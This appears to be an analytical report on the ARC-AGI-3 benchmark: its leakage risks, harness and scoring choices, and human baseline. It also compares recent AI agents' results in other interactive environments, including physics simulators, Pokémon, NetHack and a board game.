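*ARC-AGI-3* describes two kinds of overfitting. Task-specific overfitting is preparing for the exact games in the test. To show how much this can raise a score, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. Domain-specific overfitting is preparing for this type of game, for example by training on similar synthetic games.

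Hiding the games does little to prevent domain-specific overfitting. A developer can have a model write and solve new tasks in the same style, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. Repeating this could produce millions of tasks, enough that the model would need little adaptation to solve a hidden one. ARC Prize believes something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not the developers intended it.

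Models receive ARC tasks as grids of integers, each of which stands for a fixed colour in the benchmark's displays. ARC Prize's prompt to Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colours, but Gemini wrote "Target is Green (3)" in its reasoning and correctly called 6 magenta. Its training data must have included ARC tasks or text about them. However, the public tasks had been online for years, so knowing the colours doesn't show that Gemini had seen any hidden task or trained on synthetic ones.

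ARC Prize responded by hiding most of the games in ARC-AGI-3. The benchmark has 25 public games and 110 hidden ones that use different mechanisms, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize also requires providers to agree not to retain test data. It normally tests a commercial model only if the provider's API earns over $10 million a month, because it expects paying customers to push a company towards generally useful models. ARC Prize acknowledges in the policy that some leakage is still possible.

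To detect leakage, ARC Prize compares scores on the public and semi-private games and treats a narrowing gap as a possible warning. But its paper describes the public games as easier, while its policy describes them as harder. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 both scored higher on the public games, which fits the paper's description, but earlier exposure to those games could also explain it. If the public games are actually harder, leakage of the semi-private games would widen the gap. The check also stops working once a model scores nearly 100% on both sets.

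The competition provides better evidence that leakage doesn't explain all the progress. Its fully private games never pass through a commercial API. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on the previous contest, calls that contest's private set "theoretically free from leakage". Tufa Labs won this year's ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, according to Faisal. But the entrants knew the format and could prepare for it. Frieder, for instance, describes reinforcement learning on trajectories from the same software that played the test games.

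Even without leakage, the meaning of a score changes over time. ARC Prize wants to measure what Chollet calls developer-aware generalization, which is success in situations that neither the system nor its developers have met before. In March 2026, few developers had worked on such games. By November, developers had known the format for months, so a high score showed that a model could learn new games of a type its developers already knew.

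### Whether winning requires the named abilities

A system can win without fully understanding a game, as Opus 4.7 did on the first level of ka59. In the winning runs that Liu and colleagues studied, agents showed no sign of correcting 142 false conclusions about mechanisms. A system can also rely on familiar ideas in place of some exploration. ARC Prize tried to avoid resemblances to existing games, but some winning agents still drew analogies to known puzzles.

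ARC-AGI-3's design limits how much a lucky win or an analogy can add to a score. Later levels combine mechanisms and count for more, and the designers rejected games that random play could solve too often. An agent that matches the human action count throughout 55 varied games has almost certainly learned a good deal about each one. It may not have learned every rule, because it only needs a model accurate enough for the levels it plays.

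A low score is harder to interpret because it could come from poor exploration, a wrong goal, lost notes or a misread grid. *ARC-AGI-3* points out that scores for individual levels show where an agent fell behind, but not why.

### What a harness may supply

In March, ARC Prize announced that its official leaderboard would not use a harness. It wanted a model to be in the position of a person entering the testing centre for the first time, and argued that future AGI systems "will not need task-specific external handholding".

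Software always has to pass frames to the model and determine how much of the earlier interaction the model can see. OpenAI argued in July that this supposedly neutral software handicapped its models by deleting the private reasoning that OpenAI trains them to keep. The comparison with human testers supports this argument, because people remember what they were thinking one move earlier.

ARC Prize's concern was also reasonable, since a harness can supply much more than memory:

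| Example | What the harness supplies | What a high score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Program that replays human moves | The solutions | Nothing about learning |
| Reki, a competition entry | Rules that favour clicks on small, button-like shapes | Some ability to learn, with help from a designer who knew the games |
| Schema | A procedure for writing, testing and using a model of the game | That the model can learn a game when told how to investigate it |
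| Provider Adapter | The model's own earlier reasoning and a compacted history | That the model can learn a game in its provider's usual setup |

Schema is the hardest case to judge. Zeng and colleagues tell the model to work like a physicist. That advice would be useful far beyond these games, but deciding how to investigate an unfamiliar world is part of what ARC-AGI-3 is meant to test.

The Provider Adapter fits the premise better because it contains no information about the games or how to study them. But each provider manages context differently, so two companies' scores may reflect different software. According to The Decoder, Chollet called this "a potential parity issue" but accepted it as long as ARC Prize clearly reports the settings and cost.

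*ARC-AGI-3* had already predicted that the best general ideas from external harnesses would be built into models. Its example is step-by-step reasoning, which began as a way of prompting GPT-3 and later became part of OpenAI's o1. If retaining reasoning is now an ordinary API feature, turning it off is as much the tester's choice as turning it on.

### How the reporting changed from March to September

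The change took about six months. In March, ARC Prize's official scores included only results it had obtained with its own minimal setup. It put all other results on a self-reported community leaderboard and warned readers not to treat them as evidence of progress towards AGI.

In a May 1 analysis, ARC Prize attributed GPT-5.5's failures to its reasoning, particularly its switching between theories without committing to one. OpenAI's July experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol pointed to another possible cause, the loss of earlier reasoning, which may have made GPT-5.5 seem less able to commit to a theory than it was. To test this, researchers would have to run GPT-5.5 on the same games with its reasoning retained.

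On September 3, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize published results for both the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter. It said it would keep reporting both, clearly labeled. Under the March policy, Astra's only official score would have been 62.7%.

OpenAI publicised Astra's 99.9% score and presented the model as the start of an AGI era, according to TNW. ARC Prize called the result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but did not claim that Astra was AGI. When it launched the benchmark, it had warned that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI.

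OpenAI, not ARC Prize, then changed some of the published numbers. TNW reports that Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post and found that the company had altered five metrics after publication. One was Astra's hallucination rate on an internal test, which went from 4.2% to 2% and back. The altered figures that TNW lists come from benchmarks other than ARC-AGI-3.

OpenAI changed its ARC-AGI-3 figure from 98.6% in a draft for journalists to 99.99% in the live post. ARC Prize's table lists 98.6% for the Provider Adapter at maximum reasoning effort and 99.9% at high effort, so OpenAI may have switched to the better run. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion about Astra. But on the Standard harness, effort made a large difference to Astra's score, so readers need to know the effort level as well as the harness.

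Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy use "benchmaxxing" to mean rerunning a test under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI told Fortune that scores often shift in the last hours before a release, and suggested that companies explain any revision to a published figure.

### Whether the human baseline is fair

ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 with the line "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The two percentages measure different things. The first is the share of games that at least two people finished, and the second is an RHAE score. If OpenAI's estimate that the average tester scores 48% on the public games is right, a model that scores 50% on those games performs about as well as the average tester, rather than half as well.

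The human baseline is demanding because it leaves out people who failed a level. ARC Prize defends it as a measure of strong but representative performance that one exceptional player can't distort. The baseline may be too lenient in another respect, because testers earned a bonus for solving games but not for using fewer actions. They might have used fewer if ARC Prize had paid them to.

The selection of games also favours people. Developers had to revise a game that too few people finished, but not one that no AI system could solve. This suits a benchmark meant to find things people can do and AI can't, but it means a low score doesn't show how people and AI compare on unfamiliar environments in general.

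People saw the games as coloured pictures, while models in the official tests received them as text grids. ARC Prize argues that this format doesn't limit models, but the VISTA experiments suggest that it can. Switching to pictures greatly raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score in the official harness but made little difference in the finished VISTA system, so text grids seem to be a serious obstacle mainly for models that can't look up their own history.

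### What the scoring rule rewards

RHAE builds on Success weighted by Path Length, a measure from robot navigation that compares the shortest route with the route a robot took. The original measure uses the plain ratio, whereas RHAE squares it. Suppose the human baseline is 40 actions on every level of a game. An older model finishes each level in 160 actions and its successor in 50:

| Model | Linear score | Squared score |
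|---|---|---|
| Older model | 40/160 = 25% | (40/160)² = 6.25% |
| Successor | 40/50 = 80% | (40/50)² = 64% |

For the same behaviour, the successor scores 3.2 times as high as its predecessor under linear scoring and more than ten times as high under squared scoring. Squaring can therefore make steady progress look like a sudden jump. ARC Prize uses squared scoring because a linear rule would give half credit to an agent that used twice as many actions as people, making it harder to distinguish from an agent nearly as efficient as people.

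The lowest scores would still be low without squaring. Official tests stop an agent at five times the human baseline, so every level it completes earns at least 4% under squared scoring and 20% under linear scoring. A linear score can therefore be at most five times the squared one. GPT-5.5's 0.43% would have become 2.2% at best, so the model must have failed to complete most levels.

The cut-off can lower a score more than the squaring does, because an agent stopped on one level never reaches the later levels, which are worth more. ARC Prize calls the cut-off's effect negligible because a level that takes more than five times the baseline earns under 4% anyway, but this accounts only for the level itself. Suppose an agent takes six times the baseline on the second level of a six-level game while it works out the rules, and would match the baseline on all the others. It would score about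 91% without the cut-off and 4.8% with it. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 4.3 points when the VISTA researchers raised the limits on actions and time, so the actual effect for that model was much smaller than in this example.

RHAE also ignores computation, so an agent can think for an hour before pressing a key without lowering its score. ARC Prize acknowledges that time, computation and risk are also resources, and calls its choice to count only actions "opinionated". Counting only actions is suitable for measuring how much experience a system needs, which matters most where each experiment is slow or expensive, but less suitable for supporting a general claim about efficiency.

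ARC Prize therefore plots each score against its cost in dollars. Its policy limits a single semi-private run to $10,000, but every Astra run from medium to maximum effort cost between $17,332 and $48,090.

### What a near-perfect score leaves untested

ARC Prize notes that its games are deterministic and closed-ended, with a tightly limited format. Liu and colleagues propose several kinds of environment to test abilities that the games largely leave out.

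People and models both predicted some ARC-AGI-3 mechanisms before seeing them in action, because the games mostly follow ordinary ideas about objects and space. A different test could have rules that defy these expectations. Mars, a 2024 test environment by Tang and colleagues, changes the terrain, creature behaviour and task requirements so that common sense misleads the player. Designers could also program only the local interactions between parts and leave players to discover what larger combinations do.

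Another test would require the learner to accumulate evidence over many experiments. In ARC-AGI-3, an action usually has an immediate, visible effect near the object involved. If effects were delayed, the learner would have to work out which of many earlier actions caused them. Some games already have hidden variables, such as the move budget in tu93, but few rules take a long series of experiments to discover.

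Random outcomes would also change how much evidence a learner needs. In a deterministic game, pressing a lever once can show whether it opens the door or does nothing. Suppose the lever opens the door 80% of the time under one hypothesis and 20% under the other, and that both are equally likely at first. One opening raises the probability of the first hypothesis to only 80%, and it takes three in a row to reach 98%. A good learner would have to repeat the test and know when to stop, whereas in ARC-AGI-3 repeating a test usually wastes an action.

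ARC-AGI-3 deliberately has no time pressure. The environment changes only when the agent acts, so an agent can take minutes over each move without penalty. Its score therefore doesn't show whether it could learn the same rules if objects kept moving while it was thinking.

The worlds are also small enough to model exactly, and several of the best agents wrote programs that predicted nearly every cell on the screen. Liu and colleagues cite the "big world hypothesis" of Javed and Sutton (2024), that an environment can be far too complex for an agent's memory and computing power. An agent in such an environment would have to decide which details to ignore. People described ARC-AGI-3 mechanisms in rough terms more often than models did, which might help them in a more complex world, but the current games can't show whether models would adapt.

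Finally, Liu and colleagues propose tasks that require longer plans. After showing that they understood all the main mechanisms on a level, people needed an average of 95 more actions to finish it, and models with harnesses needed 49. In a harder task, the player might have to build an automatic sorting and transport system. Even after learning how each part behaves alone, the player would have to decide which parts to use and then test whether they work together.

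### Plans for ARC-AGI-4

Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. The benchmark targets what the organisers call the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas and not only known ones. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) likewise describes the subject of ARC-AGI-4 as open-ended innovation. In September, ARC Prize had also mentioned recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, as a possible subject for its next generation of benchmarks.

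AI's recent results in mathematics make the gap harder to define. The organisers cite the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude, and relate it to the goal acquisition, planning, memory and exploration that ARC-AGI-3 tests. They conclude that frontier AI can work exhaustively through open problems once someone has formalised them. A test of invention might therefore have to measure whether a system can find and formulate a worthwhile problem.

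An open-ended task would be difficult to score because it has no fixed finishing point. Every ARC-AGI-3 win condition is known in advance, and testers can count how many actions people need to reach it. Designers of an open-ended task would need another way to judge whether an idea is new and whether it is good.

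## Results in other interactive environments

GPT-6 Astra earned its near-perfect ARC-AGI-3 score in small, deterministic games, where completing a level confirms that the agent is on the right track. If its abilities are general, it should also do well in worlds that change on their own, in tasks where nothing signals success, and over days of play. Researchers have built tests for all three, but they haven't run all of them on current models.

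### AutumnBench and changed rules

An agent can win a game with a partly wrong world model, so a game score is only indirect evidence about the model. In *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) proposed testing how quickly a system can build a world model in an unfamiliar game. The games should have a new structure, make intuitive sense to people, and vary in their rules and the kinds of learning they require. Chollet is a co-author.

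Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, built AutumnBench to meet these conditions. It has 43 grid worlds, most of them 16 by 16 cells. In one, the player hunts for hidden treasure with a sensor that gives a slightly random estimate of the distance. AutumnBench follows a protocol called WorldTest, which separates learning from testing:

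1. The agent learns which type of test to expect, but not the details.
2. It explores the world with no goal or reward. It can press arrow keys, click, wait, or reset the world, for as long as it likes.
3. When it is ready, it moves to a modified version of the world with a stated objective.

Each world has three tests, for a total of 129:

- In masked-frame prediction, the agent watches a partly hidden recording and picks the missing part of the last frame from six options.
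- In change detection, one rule changes during play, and the agent must report the first step at which the world behaved differently.
- In planning, the agent must bring part of the grid into a target arrangement without using resets.

Change detection gives partial credit for late answers. If the world first behaves differently at step $t^*$ and the agent reports a later step $t$, the score is

$$\frac{1.377}{1 - x e^{-x}} - 1.178, \quad \text{where } x = \frac{t}{t^*}$$

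For a change at step 20, the agent scores 1 for answering 19 or 20, 0.71 for 40 and 0.44 for 60. Any answer before 19 scores zero, so an unsure agent does better to wait than to guess early.

Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five models from 2025: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and Qwen3-235B. The human score, defined as the 80th percentile of 20 attempts at each problem, was higher than all five models' scores in every world and on every type of test. The researchers chose the 80th percentile because some participants made little effort. On a test with only right and wrong answers, five successes in 20 are enough for a perfect human score. Each model had one attempt per problem, so the comparison exaggerates the average person's lead.

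The models also experimented differently from people, resetting and waiting less often. By the researchers' measure, resets and waits each made up about 12.5% of people's actions, but together they made up less than 7% of any model's actions. Claude never reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. Waiting is informative because 25 of the worlds visibly change on their own. If a plant grows after a click, for example, only waiting shows whether it would have grown anyway.

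After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had done before. The overlap between their actions before and after averaged 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.19 to 0.36 for the models. Repeating a sequence with one change is a controlled experiment. Warrier and colleagues caution that they haven't shown that resets caused people's better results. In ARC-AGI-3, a reset counts as an action, which discourages such experiments.

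People's actions also became more focused as they explored. The researchers measured this with normalised perplexity, which for a stretch of play with $K$ different actions and entropy $H$ is

$$\frac{2^H - 1}{K - 1}$$

An agent that uses four actions equally often has a perplexity score of 1. If it uses one of them 85% of the time and the others 5% each, it scores 0.27. People scored lower than the models, which Warrier and colleagues take as a sign of better learning. Low perplexity is ambiguous evidence of learning, though, because an agent that has settled on a false theory also acts predictably.

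The models' reasoning gives clearer evidence that they had trouble updating their beliefs. They sometimes recognised that a test observation contradicted a rule they had learned, but still used the rule to make their prediction.

Unexpectedly, the models scored higher in the 17 worlds where the same action can have different results than in the deterministic ones. People did about equally well in both. The random worlds have different rules from the others, so this doesn't show that randomness helps. To measure its effect, researchers would need to test the same world with and without randomness.

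There are no published AutumnBench results for the models that did well on ARC-AGI-3, so the gap with people describes AI in 2025.

### Discovering altered laws of physics

Simulated laboratories test whether an agent can design experiments and work out the law behind the results. One of them, NewtonBench, has 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics, according to *Model Discovery Agent* (2026). The agent chooses experiments and must recover a hidden equation. In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), the agent has a fixed number of rounds to investigate an unknown force, then submits an explanation and a program that predicts how objects will move.

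Scoring prediction and explanation separately matters because a system can predict well without explaining much. *EurekaBench* (2026) tested seven agents on scientific problems such as the flow of ice shelves. The best agents predicted about as accurately as human scientists but showed much less scientific insight.

In these tests, the agent is told there is something to discover. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removed that hint. Its system, LongChang, puts a model in a simulated room with balls and boxes and simply invites it to explore for up to 100 turns. One room has ordinary physics, and 14 others each have one altered law. In one of these, two balls rise whenever they are close together. The model can push, throw and carry objects, and it can build equipment such as a pendulum or a weighing platform.

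At the end, the model writes a report, which another language model judges. A discovery requires the correct law, including its conditions, and experiments that support every claim in the report. Of 12 models, only GPT-6 Astra made any discoveries. The table shows five of them:

| Model | Correct law | All claims supported | Both | Average turns used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.0% | 97.6% | 16.7% | 39 |
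| Claude Opus 5 | 16.7% | 0% | 0% | 86 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 7.1% | 0% | 0% | 42 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0% | 38.1% | 0% | 37 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0% | 19.0% | 0% | 11 |

Opus 5 found the law almost as often as Astra, in seven of 42 runs compared with eight. It scored zero because all its reports also made claims that its experiments didn't support. Astra's reports were usually careful but left out part of the law. In one room, it showed that the red balls it tested attract each other, but not how the force depends on distance or whether it applies to other red balls.

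Astra's successes involved hypothesis testing much like that in the games. In one room, a red and a blue ball changed colour when they collided, then changed back after a second collision. Either the balls were swapping colours or each was flipping between red and blue. Both rules predict the same result for a red and a blue ball, so Astra collided two red balls. They stayed red, which ruled out flipping.

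Noticing that something needs an explanation is a separate skill. In another room, a constant force pushes a red ball north, but pushing or throwing any object briefly pauses the force. When the ball unexpectedly started moving again, Astra postponed its planned test and investigated the delay until it found the law. Gemini 3.7 Flash observed a similar restart but continued with its original plan.

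Some models also reported laws that didn't exist. The judge rejected 13 of the 36 reports on the room with ordinary physics, though none of Astra's. For instance, DeepSeek's model concluded that a grey floor tile had less friction, because a ball travelled further on it after equal pushes. But the ball was already moving before each push, so its starting speed could explain the difference.

Yang and colleagues then tested Astra under different conditions. Telling it that laws might be altered, asking it to find any that were, and giving it a clue about the room raised its discovery rate from 16.7% to 28.6%. When Astra couldn't build equipment, the rate fell to 4.8%. Allowing 500 turns instead of 100 didn't help because Astra still stopped after about 40.

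Astra therefore did much worse in LongChang's room than in ARC-AGI-3, even when it knew what to look for. The room's standard is stricter, since an agent can win a game without stating every condition of its rules. An agent in a game can also tell that its theory is incomplete when the level fails to end, whereas nothing in the room prevents a model from stopping too soon.

Hidden variables can make a law impossible to identify, however well the agent reasons. *LLM-IDEA* (2026) tests this by keeping a law fixed and changing only how the agent can observe it, so that in one version the data provably can't determine the law. A weight on a spring gives a simple example. If the spring's stiffness is $k$ and the mass is $m$, the angular frequency $\omega$ of the bouncing satisfies

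$$\omega^2 = \frac{k}{m}$$

An agent that only watches the weight bounce can learn $\omega^2$, the ratio of $k$ to $m$, but not either value separately, however long it watches. To find both, it has to add weight. Suppose $\omega^2$ is 4, and adding 1 kilogram lowers it to 3. Then $k = 4m$ and $k = 3(m+1)$, so $m$ is 3 kilograms and $k$ is 12 newtons per metre.

### Pokémon and NetHack

Long commercial games test whether an agent can pursue a plan over thousands of actions. They are much weaker tests of rule discovery, because models were trained on text about the most popular ones. Pokémon's maps, rules and walkthroughs, for example, are widely available online.

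The harness makes the results even harder to interpret. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) notes that Gemini 2.5 Pro took 406 hours to finish Pokémon Blue and GPT-5 finished its game in 6,470 steps, but the two runs used different harnesses and different measures. To separate the effect of the model from that of the harness, the paper compares systems by how they represent the game state and by their tools, memory, feedback and fine-tuning.

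Five models also played the opening of Pokémon Emerald, up to the first gym leader, using the same harness, which supplied route-finding and separate agents for battles and puzzles. Gemini 3 Flash was the fastest model, averaging about 2 hours and 24 minutes, compared with 1 hour and 22 minutes for an average person. In March 2026, Karten and colleagues reported that no frontier model had made real progress without a sophisticated harness.

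Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 finished Pokémon FireRed from screenshots alone, with no maps or navigation aids. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra autonomously completed the puzzle game Portal in 24 hours for $571, according to Tom's Hardware. Portal is also a famous game with many published solutions.

Claude's attempts at Pokémon Red show how hard it can be to identify which ability a failing model lacks. Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026, after Opus 4.6 had been stuck for months in a cave where the player pushes boulders onto floor switches. *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokémon* attributes the success mainly to better vision, which let Opus 4.7 see the switches. A viewer disagrees in a comment on the post, recalling that Opus 4.6 had noticed the odd-looking tile and sometimes guessed that it was a switch, but usually dismissed it as decoration. If so, the model's main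 problem was failing to test a good hypothesis. The harness also changed between the two runs, so comparing them can't settle which explanation is right.

A hobbyist who writes as qingze tried to measure how much prior knowledge helps. In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, qingze gave Fable 5 only screenshots, its own notes and the game's buttons, and told it not to rely on what it remembered about Pokémon. Fable 5 still wrote down an errand involving Oak's Parcel, an item it didn't receive until 141 turns later.

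For *The Brave Wanderer*, qingze ran the same model and harness on a fan-made game from January 2026 that is probably not in the model's training data. Each run lasted 2,000 turns.

| Measure | FireRed | Fan-made game |
|---|---|---|
| Progress, in human playing time | 2.5 to 3 hours | 40 to 60 minutes |
| Cost | $73.50 | $113.44 |
| Times the model wrote "blocked" | 264 | 905 |
| Repeated screens | 8% | 11% |

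Fable 5 did learn some of the new game's rules, including that it could surf on light blue water but not on dark blue. Its main weakness was navigation. It walked past a building it later needed for a quest, then couldn't work out how to get back. The threefold difference in progress may not come entirely from prior knowledge, because qingze ran each game only once and the fan-made game begins in a harder maze. For a fairer test, qingze plans to keep FireRed's rules and rearrange its map.

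NetHack's rules are well documented, but each game generates a new dungeon, so an agent can't memorise the map. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026), GPT-5 averaged 4.64% on a measure of progress when it could use skills written as code, and 1.78% when it chose individual commands. The skills also cut the cost per game from $50.41 to $6.44. GPT-5.6 scored higher with Fox and colleagues' searchable log, but that score was the best of five attempts, so it isn't directly comparable with GPT-5's averages. Neither study tested GPT-6 Astra.

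### Learning from repeated play

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, chose a more obscure game, Earthborne Rangers, to test whether models improve with practice. In this card-based board game, a player explores a wilderness and can complete up to 21 objectives. An experienced person takes two to four hours to play through the part that Epoch AI uses. Models receive the rulebook but must discover which objectives count. They normally play ten times, taking notes as they go, and are scored on the better of their last two playthroughs.

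Epoch AI published the first results on July 1 in *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026). GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed little sign of improvement, even over 30 playthroughs. They kept choosing similar decks of cards, although the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst. They also took too much "fatigue", which uses up the deck and ends the day. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both took 2.1 points of fatigue per round, compared with about 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play.

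That title was out of date by the autumn. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that frontier models since GPT-6 Astra score above the median of 13 human players on average and occasionally match the best. The players had varying experience of the game. Astra and the best human player had both found a card that let them avoid much of the fatigue and travel. Epoch AI then banned the card and published Astra's score from a run without it.

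A high score could mean only that a model starts out strong. To measure learning, Epoch AI takes a model's score after the full ten playthroughs and subtracts its score when it has only two, both of which count. In July, this difference was around zero or negative. By October, it was five objectives for Claude Opus 5.5 in one setup and between two and three for other frontier models. Epoch AI attributes the improvement to better notes. An outside audit in July had found that models often left contradictions in their notes and filled the notes with irrelevant anecdotes.

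### Unfamiliar software and devices

There is little good evidence about whether AI systems can learn how an unfamiliar program or machine works by using it. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) measured performance on 134 real-world tasks during 12 hours of interaction. It fits the average score after $t$ hours with the curve

$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

where $S_{\max}$ is the eventual ceiling, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time needed to reach half of it and $\beta$ controls how gradual the rise is. With the values for GPT-5.5 (0.60, 0.9 hours and 0.53), the score rises from 0.31 after one hour to 0.48 after 12. But an agent also gets more work done in 12 hours than in one, so the curve doesn't show how much of the gain comes from learning how the environment works.

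Robot tests mostly measure whether a system can carry out a known task. In *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026), an agent listed as Astra succeeded in every attempt to put a remote control in its holder but in only 15% of attempts to install a gear. The need for precise movement could explain the difference, and neither task requires the agent to discover how a device works. A better test of that ability would give the agent a machine with unlabelled controls and hidden rules, then measure how many attempts it needs to operate it.

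### Which abilities carry over

The evidence that abilities carry over to other environments is strongest for hypothesis testing and memory. Astra chose informative experiments in a physics simulator as well as in grid games, and several recent models improved at a long board game by using their own notes. World-model induction carries over less completely, since Astra often found part of a physical law but not all the conditions under which it holds.

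Exploration seems to depend on having a reason to continue. Astra explored efficiently when it had levels to win but stopped exploring LongChang with hundreds of turns left. Training or instructions that encourage a model to look for gaps in its theory might help, but Yang and colleagues didn't use prompts that tested this separately.

These tests barely measure goal inference. AutumnBench states the objective before scoring begins, and models already know how to win at Pokémon. Earthborne Rangers comes closest to testing it, but its rulebook gives models much of the information that ARC-AGI-3 withholds. None of these studies measured whether learning one environment helps an agent learn a different one, so there is less evidence about transfer than about any of the other abilities.
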